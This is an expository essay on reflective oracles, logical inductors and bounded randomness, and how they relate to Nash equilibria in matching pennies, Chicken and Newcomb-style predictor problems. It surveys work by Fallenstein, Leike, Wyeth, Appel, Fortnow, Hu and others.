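For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that turns the questions into a game. If there are n questions and each program consults the oracle at most B times, only about questions in the set, the game has n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium gives consistent answers. The game for the contrary program has three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of saying yes. The second copies that probability to supply an independent sample of the answer, and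 the third plays a variant of matching pennies against the second to keep the copied probability correct.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison program simulates what each action would cause and outputs 1 with probability

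(1 + u₁ − u₀)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. So the agent takes the better action, and may choose at random if the two are equally good. With more than two actions, it compares them in pairs and keeps the better one each time.

The simulated environment may contain other agents of this kind. This doesn't bring back the loop, because each agent only queries the oracle, and answering the query doesn't require running the program in question.

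If several such agents play a game, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. A player can gain by deviating only if it sometimes takes a worse action, and a correct oracle's answers never lead it to do so. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let Even show heads with probability p and Odd with probability q. For Even, heads is worth q and tails 1 − q, so Even's comparison program outputs 1 with probability q. Even is effectively asking whether Odd will show heads more than half the time. For Odd, heads is worth 1 − p and tails p, so Odd's comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

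If q were above 1/2, the oracle would make Even always show heads. Odd's comparison program would then output 1 with probability 0, so Odd would always show tails and q would be 0, which contradicts the assumption. A value below 1/2 fails in the same way, so q = 1/2. Odd chooses at random only if its two actions are equally good, which requires p = 1/2.

Changing one player's payoffs can change the other player's probabilities. Suppose Even gets only 1/3 for matching on tails, while Odd's payoffs stay the same. Even is indifferent when q = (1 − q)/3, so Odd now shows heads a quarter of the time, even though Odd still gains as much from winning with heads as with tails. Even continues to show heads half the time. For Odd, 1/4 is the only probability at which the oracle's answers to both players can be correct, although neither program contains that number.

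### Where the random draws come from

Self-reference determines how often the oracle answers yes, but the oracle draws each individual answer at random, as its definition allows. The players don't need their own source of randomness because the oracle provides it.

This makes the oracle case different from deterministic self-prediction, which anyone with enough time can reproduce. An observer who has the players' programs and the oracle's full list of probabilities still can't correctly predict a coin in matching pennies more than half the time.

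The consistency conditions also don't imply that the draws are independent, so Fallenstein and colleagues assume independence. If the oracle used the same draw for Even and Odd, each could still show heads half the time, but the coins would match every round and Even would always win. The equilibrium theorem therefore relies on independence as well as correct probabilities.

A designer can't replace the draws with a computable pseudorandom sequence in this setting. The programs have no time limit, so the contrary program could compute the next term of the sequence and do the opposite.

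### Who chooses the equilibrium?

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle leads to it. Other problems have more than one consistent solution. Suppose a compliant program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes. It may always output 1, never output 1, or output 1 with probability 1/2. Different reflective oracles give different solutions, and all of them answer correctly.

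The same happens with the two drivers in Chicken. Under one oracle, A always goes straight and B always swerves. Under another, they swap roles, and under a third, each goes straight 10% of the time. The programs and payoffs are the same in all three cases. If A consulted the first oracle and B the second, both would go straight and crash, because each oracle's answers are reliable only about drivers who consult that oracle.

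The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford described reflective oracles as a way to model agents that reach Nash equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". Each player does choose a best reply by its own faculties, but the players agree on which equilibrium to play because they share an oracle, and the theory doesn't explain how they came to share it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory and calls the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. It suggests that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

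The objection that coordination is smuggled in through the oracle is therefore fair for games like Chicken. It is weaker for matching pennies, where the players have nothing to agree on and the oracle supplies only independent draws. Because the draws are independent, one driver's answer in Chicken carries no information about the other's, so the oracle can't act as the umpire of a correlated equilibrium in a single round.

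One response is to look for an oracle that selects a good equilibrium. *reflective oracles and superationality*, a post that grew out of an exchange with Jessica Taylor, asks whether agents with these oracles can do better than Nash equilibrium. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* describes an obstacle, which is that a fixed-point argument requires convex sets and the sets involved may not be convex. The game of Chicken illustrates why. In two of its equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so nobody crashes. But if each driver plays the average of its strategies in these two equilibria, each goes straight half the time, and they crash in a quarter of the rounds.

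An adviser faces a similar choice when its public forecast affects the outcome. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's theorem to show that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. There may be several such forecasts, and an adviser that picks one has some control over what happens. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes treating all self-fulfilling values equally and answering with a set. This would remove the bias from the advice, but a driver who must swerve or go straight would still have to choose from the set.

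### Beliefs that include the true opponent

In Fallenstein's theorem, each player's comparison program contains the other player's program. Players in a repeated game usually don't know each other's programs at the start. Kalai and Lehrer's condition for Bayesian learners is that each assigns a positive probability to the opponent's real strategy, which is known as having a grain of truth.

This is difficult because a player's best reply is often more complicated than any strategy the player considers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any belief about these strategies is also one of them, so both players have a grain of truth. If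 the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best reply may no longer be a strategy they consider.

Leike and colleagues let each player consider every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out. This class includes all ordinary computable strategies. It also includes the best replies to beliefs about the whole class, because a program can use the oracle to estimate and compare the values of actions. Two Bayesian players can therefore each give positive probability to the other's strategy, even though neither is simpler than the other.

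They also show that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit: an ordinary program can produce better and better approximations to the oracle's probabilities, but there is no general way to tell how good the current one is. At stage k, the program assigns answers to the first k questions, using only multiples of 2^−k as probabilities. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps each and checks whether any of the answers are already wrong. If it finds no errors, it refines the answers and adds another question. If no extension works, it goes back and tries different answers. It goes back only finitely often at each level, so the approximations converge.

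No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle outright. If one could, the contrary program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes about it, and do the opposite without consulting the oracle. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle's probability would have to be 0 or 1, but either would be wrong because the program does the opposite. Even in the limit, a program can compute only the oracle's probabilities, and a player that uses them still needs random draws.

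Having a grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies who don't know the rules or that they have an opponent. Even repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Odd always shows heads, so Even wins two thirds of the rounds. Odd could win every round by showing the opposite of Even's next coin, but it initially believes that if it departs from its routine, it will very probably never win again. Winning a third of the rounds looks better, so Odd never tries anything else. Even has similar beliefs, so it never tries showing heads every time, which would win every round.

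Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the probability that each player's strategy is within any fixed margin of a best reply tends to 1. The result holds for any computable game, even if the players don't know its rules. The exploration again depends on random draws, this time from both the sampling procedure and the oracle.

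### How Bayesian players come to be indifferent

Leike and colleagues had also claimed, without proof, that their class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions when the game is known. Wyeth and colleagues prove this and drop the requirement that players know their opponents are Bayesian. They also extend the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number and give fuller proofs for unknown games.

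In their version of matching pennies, Bayesian players who know the game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If they care almost entirely about the current round, each shows heads about half the time. This is surprising because some definite action is always at least as good as any mixture, so a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

It also seems to conflict with a theorem by Foster and Young. Rational players can randomise only when their options are exactly tied, and under the theorem such ties have probability zero when payoffs vary at random. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only countably many games, so payoffs can't vary over every real number.

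Their other reply concerns programs that never finish. Each player's beliefs include such programs as possible opponents, and the oracle determines how their missing probability is divided between heads and tails. This lets it shift the players' forecasts until heads and tails are exactly equal in value, the coincidence that Foster and Young thought too unlikely. This answers the impossibility theorem, but it requires the oracle to do more than supply random draws.

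John Nachbar's impossibility results assume, among other things, that every strategy in the class has a deterministic replacement, also in the class, that always chooses an action to which the original gives at least a fixed positive probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy with no such replacement. Given a list of all programs, it does the opposite of program t in round t. Any deterministic program in the class is on the list, so in at least one round it chooses an action to which this strategy gives zero probability.

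### Agents inside the world they predict

Later work applies the oracle to agents that predict themselves along with everything else. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment and plans the best course of action. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI isn't computable, so it can't consider environments that contain AIXI itself or another agent like it.

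Self-AIXI replaces planning with self-prediction. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will later act as it predicts. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a version whose actual strategy is among those it considers possible. This makes its beliefs about itself consistent but doesn't guarantee good choices, because a forecast of poor future actions can make a good present action look bad.

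Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. A known proof that self-predicting agents approach optimal behaviour needs an extra condition, roughly that relying on the self-forecast doesn't do much more harm after an action the agent rarely takes. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for beliefs that favour simpler programs in the usual way. Instead of meeting the condition, their agents can plan further ahead over time.

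Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, which is tied to one particular predictor. A program supplies a history and a number p, and the oracle returns whether the predictor's probability for the next bit is above p. The predictor averages the forecasts of programs that can consult this same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle ignores programs that don't finish instead of dividing their missing probability. The drawbacks are that all agents must start with the same beliefs, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether there is only one such predictor for given initial beliefs, so the problem of selection may remain.

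Their agents use evidential decision theory and may treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. They therefore approach a different kind of equilibrium, in which a player's choice can be best given its beliefs even if it isn't a best reply in Nash's sense.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) returns to prediction alone. Its predictor combines all programs that can consult a given reflective oracle, giving shorter ones more weight, and is itself one of these programs. A rule that revises some of the predictor's forecasts therefore produces another forecaster that is already in the combination.

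Suppose two forecasters each score the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to each bit that occurred. On every sequence, the revised forecaster can beat the predictor by at most a fixed total number of points, which depends on the length of the rule. For example, if half the bits were 1 when the forecast was near 30%, changing those forecasts to 50% would gain about 126 points per thousand such bits. The gain would eventually exceed any fixed limit, so the predictor can't keep making this mistake. The rule has to work from approximate forecasts, so it can't change abruptly at an exact value. Traders betting against a logical inductor have the same restriction.

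## Opponents that can compute the choice, and copies that share it

An agent may be unable to predict its own choice even though someone else can predict it exactly. Alex Appel analysed a variant of Newcomb's problem in which this costs the agent nearly all the money it hopes to win. A predictor offers two boxes, one shiny and one blank, and the agent may take only one. The predictor has already run the agent's program to see which box it will take, and has put $1,000 in the other. The agent also values the shiny box itself at $10.

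### A predictor with a copy of the program

Suppose the agent plays every day. It uses a logical inductor to estimate what each box would pay and takes the one with the higher estimate. It doesn't need exploration, because after each round it can work out what the other box contained. Let q be its probability of taking the shiny box. The money is in the blank box whenever the agent takes the shiny one, and the other way round, so the expected values are

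shiny box: 10 + 1,000(1 − q),

blank box: 1,000q.

As in Death in Damascus, a box looks worse the more strongly the agent expects to take it. The two boxes look equally good when q = 1,010/2,000 = 50.5%, and each then seems to be worth $505. In the long run, the agent takes the shiny box about 50.5% of the time, in an order that the inductor can't predict. But the predictor knows the order, so the agent always gets an empty box. It earns $10 when that box is shiny and nothing otherwise, which averages $5.05.

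Appel's own figures, 50.25%, $502.50 and $5.025, don't fit the payoffs he gives. At 50.25%, the shiny box seems to be worth $507.50 and the blank one $502.50, so the agent would still prefer the shiny box.

If the agent tossed a coin with a 50.5% chance of "shiny", and the predictor couldn't foresee the toss, it would average at least $500 a day wherever the predictor put the money. Without such a coin, the most it can get is $10 a day, by taking the shiny box every time. Its unpredictable switching earns it only about half that. The inductor's estimates are about $505 for each box and about $5 for whichever box the agent takes. The agent's rule compares only the estimates for the two boxes, so the $5 estimate never affects its choice.

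One objection is that the problem is rigged against this agent. If the predictor runs this agent's program even when someone else is choosing, a visitor who always takes the blank box earns an average of $505. The problem is still fair by one common definition, because anyone who takes the same box on the same day gets the same amount. Appel proposes a stricter definition, under which an agent must not be able to earn more by optimising for some other environment. The problem fails this test, because an agent that wrongly believed that only the blank box pays would always take it and earn the same average of $505 as the visitor. If the predictor instead runs the program of whoever is choosing, every deterministic agent gets either $0 or $10, and Appel counts the problem as fair. He still finds his definition inadequate for general use, because it allows problems that treat some other kind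 of agent unfairly.

### When showing heads every time is best

Appel gives a similar example using matching pennies in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. The opponent is a much stronger logical inductor that can work out everything the agent does except its rare explorations. The agent wins if the coins differ and gets a small payoff if both show heads. For example, it might get 1 if the coins differ, 0.1 if both show heads and 0 if both show tails.

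In the Nash equilibrium against an equally strong opponent, the agent would show heads half the time, the opponent would show heads about 53% of the time, and the agent would average 0.53. The stronger opponent matches every deliberate choice, so the agent always scores 0.1 when it deliberately shows heads and 0 when it deliberately shows tails. It therefore does best by showing heads every time. If it deliberately showed heads only half the time, it would average 0.05, however irregular the order seemed to it.

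The agent doesn't learn this directly. If it showed tails only when exploring, every tails would surprise the opponent and earn 1. Tails would then look ten times as good as heads, so the agent would start to show tails deliberately. The opponent foresees these deliberate choices, so they earn nothing. The two sides look equally good once explorations make up a tenth of all tails, because tails then earns 0.1 on average. As the share of explorations tends to zero, so does the total share of tails, which is ten times as large.

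In the limit, both players show heads every time. This is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium, because the agent would gain by showing tails if the opponent's choice stayed the same. The independence assumption in Appel's convergence theorem excludes cases like this.

### Copies that make the same choice

Two copies of a deterministic agent that consult the same inductor always make the same choice, even if neither can predict it. How well the copies do depends on the game. The figures below follow from determinism alone, for copies that take each action half the time.

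| Game | Players with independent fair coins | Two copies with the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| both win if their choices are equal | win 50% of rounds | win every round |
| both win if their choices differ | win 50% of rounds | lose every round |
| matching pennies | each wins 50% of rounds | Even wins every round |

Copies can solve the second game if their inputs differ in a way they can use. For example, if one copy receives the label "first player" and the other "second player", their shared program can show heads for the first label and tails for the second, and the copies win every round. This solution uses no randomness, but its choices are easy to predict.

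Appel's work on asymptotic decision theory includes a version of Chicken in which two copies have access to random numbers as well as self-prediction. A driver gets 0.8 for swerving, whatever the other does, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 for a crash. If both drivers swerve with probability s and draw their random numbers independently, each gets an average of

0.8s + (1 − s)s.

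This is highest at s = 0.9, where each gets 0.81. Copies that always make the same choice can get at most 0.8, by always swerving, so independent draws add 0.01.

The agent has two models of the game and follows whichever predicts a higher payoff. In the first model, the opponent adopts whatever policy the agent adopts, so the best policy is to swerve 90% of the time, with a predicted payoff of 0.81. In the second, the opponent is a copy of the agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the policy the agent is considering, so the agent should choose the best response to its forecast of the copy's behaviour.

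The agent can't keep following either model. If it predictably follows the first, its copy swerves 90% of the time, and the second model predicts 0.9 for going straight, which beats the first model's 0.81. If it predictably follows the second, it goes straight when it expects its copy to swerve more than 80% of the time and swerves otherwise. Its forecast settles at 80%, where both actions are worth 0.8, so the first model's 0.81 looks better again.

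Appel is moderately sure, but hasn't proved, that there is only one stable outcome. In it, the agent can't predict which model it will follow, but it follows the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. It swerves 90% of the time under the first model and always goes straight under the second. Its copy therefore swerves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.81 under both models. But the copies always follow the same model. They average 0.81 on the 90% of days when they follow the first, and on the other 10% both go straight, crash and get 0. Each therefore averages 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than if both had swerved every time.

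The same difficulty arises when one planner gives orders to many agents. *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Hu, 2008) takes an example from Luce and Raiffa in which two air commanders each instruct their pilots for a large number of identical fights. A mixed strategy here is the share of pilots who receive each instruction. If every pilot ran the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they would all act alike, and each share would be 0% or 100%. Numbering the pilots solves this by letting each use a different term of an irregular sequence.

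### Opponents that work through a list of programs

An opponent who has a deterministic player's program and slightly more time than the program needs can win every round of matching pennies, even if the player does the opposite of what a logical inductor forecasts.

Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994) shows that the opponent doesn't need to know the program in advance. Suppose Odd knows only that Even's program runs in polynomial time, so that its time for each move is at most some fixed power of the number of rounds played. Odd lists all programs of this kind and assumes that Even is using the first one until Odd loses a round, then switches to the second, and so on. Eventually Odd reaches Even's program, or one that makes the same choices from then on, and never loses again. Odd's method is computable, but it doesn't run in polynomial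 time.

Odd may lose many rounds before reaching the right program. If the list is finite, Odd can lose far fewer by following the majority prediction of the programs that still fit Even's past choices. Every loss then rules out at least half of those programs, so with a million candidates Odd loses at most 19 rounds.

Odd doesn't need much time against very simple programs. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, and the opponent's last move determines which state it enters next. Fortnow and Whang describe a polynomial-time strategy that eventually wins every round of matching pennies against any finite automaton, after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of states. In the prisoner's dilemma, finding the best reply can take exponentially long, because an automaton might defect until the other player makes a particular sequence of moves. In matching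 pennies, the best reply wins one penny whichever side the automaton shows, so earlier moves can't change how much Odd can win in a round.

### Irregular play without self-prediction

Irregular play can also come from programs that react to each other but don't predict themselves. In June 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram published *Games between Programs*, an experiment in which many small deterministic programs played matching pennies against each other. He scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

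He began with finite automata, of which there are 22 distinct ones with two states and 956 with three. When two automata play, their moves eventually repeat in a cycle no longer than the product of their numbers of states, so at most four rounds when each has two states. The best two-state automaton averages about 0.15 against all the two-state automata, while the best three-state one averages 0.59 against them.

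Wolfram also repeatedly made random changes to a ten-state automaton, keeping each change that didn't lower its average payoff. The resulting automaton eventually won every round against all 22 two-state automata. It settled into different groups of its ten states against different opponents, so it effectively contained a separate winning routine for each kind of opponent. It did less well against the three-state automata, averaging 0.60.

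Play stayed irregular for longer with cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells by a simple rule. The starting row is all of the opponent's past moves, and the last cell after the updates determines the next move. Since the row grows every round, the play doesn't have to repeat. Rules 6 and 7, which behave simply on their own, produced a game with no sign of a repeating pattern, and after 500 rounds it was still unclear which would win.

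Anyone who has both rules can compute every move of such a game, and the experiment doesn't identify any class of observers that can't predict it. Complicated behaviour didn't help the programs win, either. Wolfram found no strong relation between complexity and payoff among the three-state automata. Among the cellular automata, the highest scorers usually behaved simply, while those with the most complicated behaviour averaged close to zero, which is also the expected payoff from flipping a fair coin.

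### How much secret randomness a repeated game needs

An opponent who knows a program can't compute its choices in this way if they also depend on a secret, such as random bits drawn before the game. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that if the opponent has unlimited computing power, the only Nash equilibrium requires each player to use a new random bit every round, or n bits over n rounds.

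Suppose Even has only b random bits, with b less than n, and Odd knows Even's program but not the bits. There are then 2^b possible versions of Even, one for each value of the bits. Each round, Odd predicts the side that most of the remaining versions would show, then crosses out every version that would have shown a different side from Even's.

If a fraction m of the versions are in the majority, Odd wins an average of 2m − 1 pennies in that round. Odd also learns something about the secret, on average

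−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

bits. These two amounts always add up to at least 1. If the versions split evenly, Odd wins nothing on average but learns one full bit. If they all agree, Odd learns nothing but is certain to win a penny. There are only b bits to learn, so over the whole game Odd must win at least n − b pennies on average. A player who has 100 random bits for 1,000 rounds therefore loses at least 900 pennies on average.

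No exact equilibrium is possible if either player has fewer than n bits, but an approximate one may be. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε per round by changing strategy. Budinich and Fortnow prove that two players with the same number of bits can reach such an equilibrium if and only if each has at least (1 − ε)n. For example, in a 1,000-round game, players with 900 bits each can choose at random for the first 900 rounds. In the last 100, Even always shows heads and Odd alternates, so each wins half of them. Either player could exploit the other's pattern, but would gain only 100 pennies, or 0.1 per round over the whole game.

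If later rounds matter less than earlier ones, a limited supply of random bits can be almost enough for an infinite game. For example, if each round counts 1% less than the one before, Budinich and Fortnow's formula implies that each player needs only 917 bits to ensure that neither could gain more than a hundredth of a penny in total by deviating.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend these results to other games and to players who don't toss fair coins. They measure a strategy's randomness by its entropy, which is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin but only 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Neyman and Okada (1999), in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*, had already used an entropy measure to study games in which one player's strategy has limited randomness and the other player is unrestricted.

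Hubáček and colleagues prove that the randomness required grows in proportion to the number of rounds in every two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss and an equilibrium requires random choice. Some other games need only a fixed amount for any number of rounds, provided that, for each player, the game has an equilibrium that gives that player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. The threat of losing this higher payoff later can keep players to a predictable schedule. Matching pennies has no such threat, because the equilibrium gives each player zero and a player can always secure an average of zero by tossing a coin.

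In these results, players have a limited supply of random bits, but using them does not reduce their payoffs. Hubáček and colleagues also mention work by Halpern and Pass, who showed that rock-paper-scissors may have no Nash equilibrium if randomising reduces a player's payoff.

### Stretching a short secret

To follow the majority, Odd has to consider every possible value of the secret. A 256-bit secret has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for any computer to check. So a player can use a short random seed to generate a long sequence of choices that no faster method can predict either.

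Such generators rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient method can invert except with negligible probability. Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator based on a one-way function f that maps each string of some fixed length to a unique string of the same length. Its seed consists of two secret strings, x and y. The player computes f(x), then f(f(x)), and so on until there are n strings. Each string gives one bit, which is 0 if the string and y both have a 1 in an even number of places, and 1 otherwise. The player uses the bits in reverse order, so each choice comes from an earlier string than the previous choice did. Even an observer who knew y and all the strings used so far would have to invert f to find the next string.

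Budinich and Fortnow prove that if one-way functions exist, an efficient opponent can gain almost nothing against a player who uses a good pseudorandom generator. Suppose an efficient opponent could win some round noticeably more than half the time. One could then test whether an unknown sequence came from the generator by having the opponent play against it. The opponent wins each round exactly half the time against real coin tosses, so a higher rate would reveal the generator. But no efficient test can distinguish a good generator from coin tosses, so no such opponent exists.

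The seed can be much shorter than the game. If players are limited to polynomial time, n^δ bits are enough for a game of n rounds, for any fixed δ above zero, provided n is large. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would need 1,000 bits. Budinich and Fortnow also prove the converse, that such short seeds give equilibria of this kind only if one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, and Hubáček and colleagues call their existence the major open problem of cryptography.

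Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can exploit any player whose randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The opponent uses the moves so far to reconstruct the player's secret, until the player's choices are effectively deterministic. This strategy guarantees only a small advantage. An opponent with unlimited time can win an amount proportional to the missing randomness, but how much an efficient opponent can win is an open question.

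A player with more computing time than its opponent can use an even shorter seed. For a game of n rounds, Budinich and Fortnow consider a seed of M log₂ n bits, which has n^M possible values. An opponent limited to n^k steps, with k below M, can't try them all. They prove that such a seed is enough if M is a large enough multiple of k, under the additional assumption that certain slow computations have no large shortcuts. For a million rounds and M = 5, the seed would have about 100 bits.

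The logical inductor also has more computing time than the traders that bet against it, but an agent that consults it uses no seed. This is possible because each trader must be a single program that works for every day, and it can't contain the answers for infinitely many days. Budinich and Fortnow's players are circuits, and an opponent may use a different circuit for each length of game. A circuit for a game of n rounds can have n moves built in, so for any deterministic player without a secret, some circuit wins every round.

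If each copy has its own secret seed, an efficient observer can't distinguish the copies' choices from independent coin tosses. If the copies share a seed, they still always make the same choice as each other, but an efficient opponent without the seed can't predict it.

### Fixed sequences that are too complex to predict

Hu's *Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies* (2014) presents a theory of unpredictable play without random seeds or time limits. Each player has its own oracle and may use any deterministic strategy that a program with access to that oracle can carry out. A player's overall payoff is its average payoff over an infinite game.

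Hu proved in the 2008 working paper that matching pennies has no equilibrium if both players can compute exactly the same things. Whatever Even does, Odd can compute it and win every round, and Even can do the same to Odd. This includes two players limited to ordinary programs but with unlimited time. If one player's oracle is sufficiently more complex than the other's, there is an equilibrium in which that player fully exploits the other.

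For neither player to gain an advantage, each must be able to produce a sequence that is incompressible for the other. A sequence is incompressible for a player if every description of its first T choices, using any method that the player's oracle can carry out, needs at least T − b bits, where b is a constant that may depend on the method but not on T. If both players can produce such sequences, playing suitable ones is an equilibrium, and each player wins half the rounds in the long run. No chance is involved, because each player has settled every choice in advance.

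Ordinary programs can't produce such sequences. A program's first T choices are fully described by the program and the number T, which together take only about log₂ T bits plus a constant. An agent that runs an ordinary program, including one that consults a logical inductor, therefore can't play Hu's equilibrium. Such an agent can be unpredictable only to observers with limited time or information.

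The result also depends on the game being infinite. Hu proves that there is no equilibrium if later rounds count for less. An opponent's program can have any finite opening built in, so it can win the early rounds, which count most. Random bits drawn in secret don't have this weakness, because the opponent can't know which opening to build in.

Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, reverse the usual order of explanation and define randomness through the game. A sequence of choices is random for a class of opponents if none of them can find a pattern in it that lets them win. Counting heads and tails isn't enough to find every pattern. Writing the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another, gives

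0110111001011101111000…

In the long run, all blocks of the same length are equally common in this sequence, but an opponent who recognises the sequence wins every round.

Pavlovic and colleagues treat a pattern as a way of describing the sequence in fewer bits. For any one method of description, fewer than 1 in 512 sequences of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. An opponent with a more powerful programming language can detect more patterns, so fewer sequences count as random.

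A sequence can be safe to play even if it fails some tests of randomness. Hu shows that one of the equilibrium strategies in matching pennies has more heads than tails at every point in the game. A fair coin would eventually lose such a lead with probability 1, so a statistician could tell the sequence from coin flips. But the lead becomes negligible as a share of all rounds, and an opponent can't use it to win more than half of them in the long run. Hu concludes that if players' choices in tennis serves or penalty kicks fail some test of randomness, this does not by itself show that the players have departed from equilibrium.
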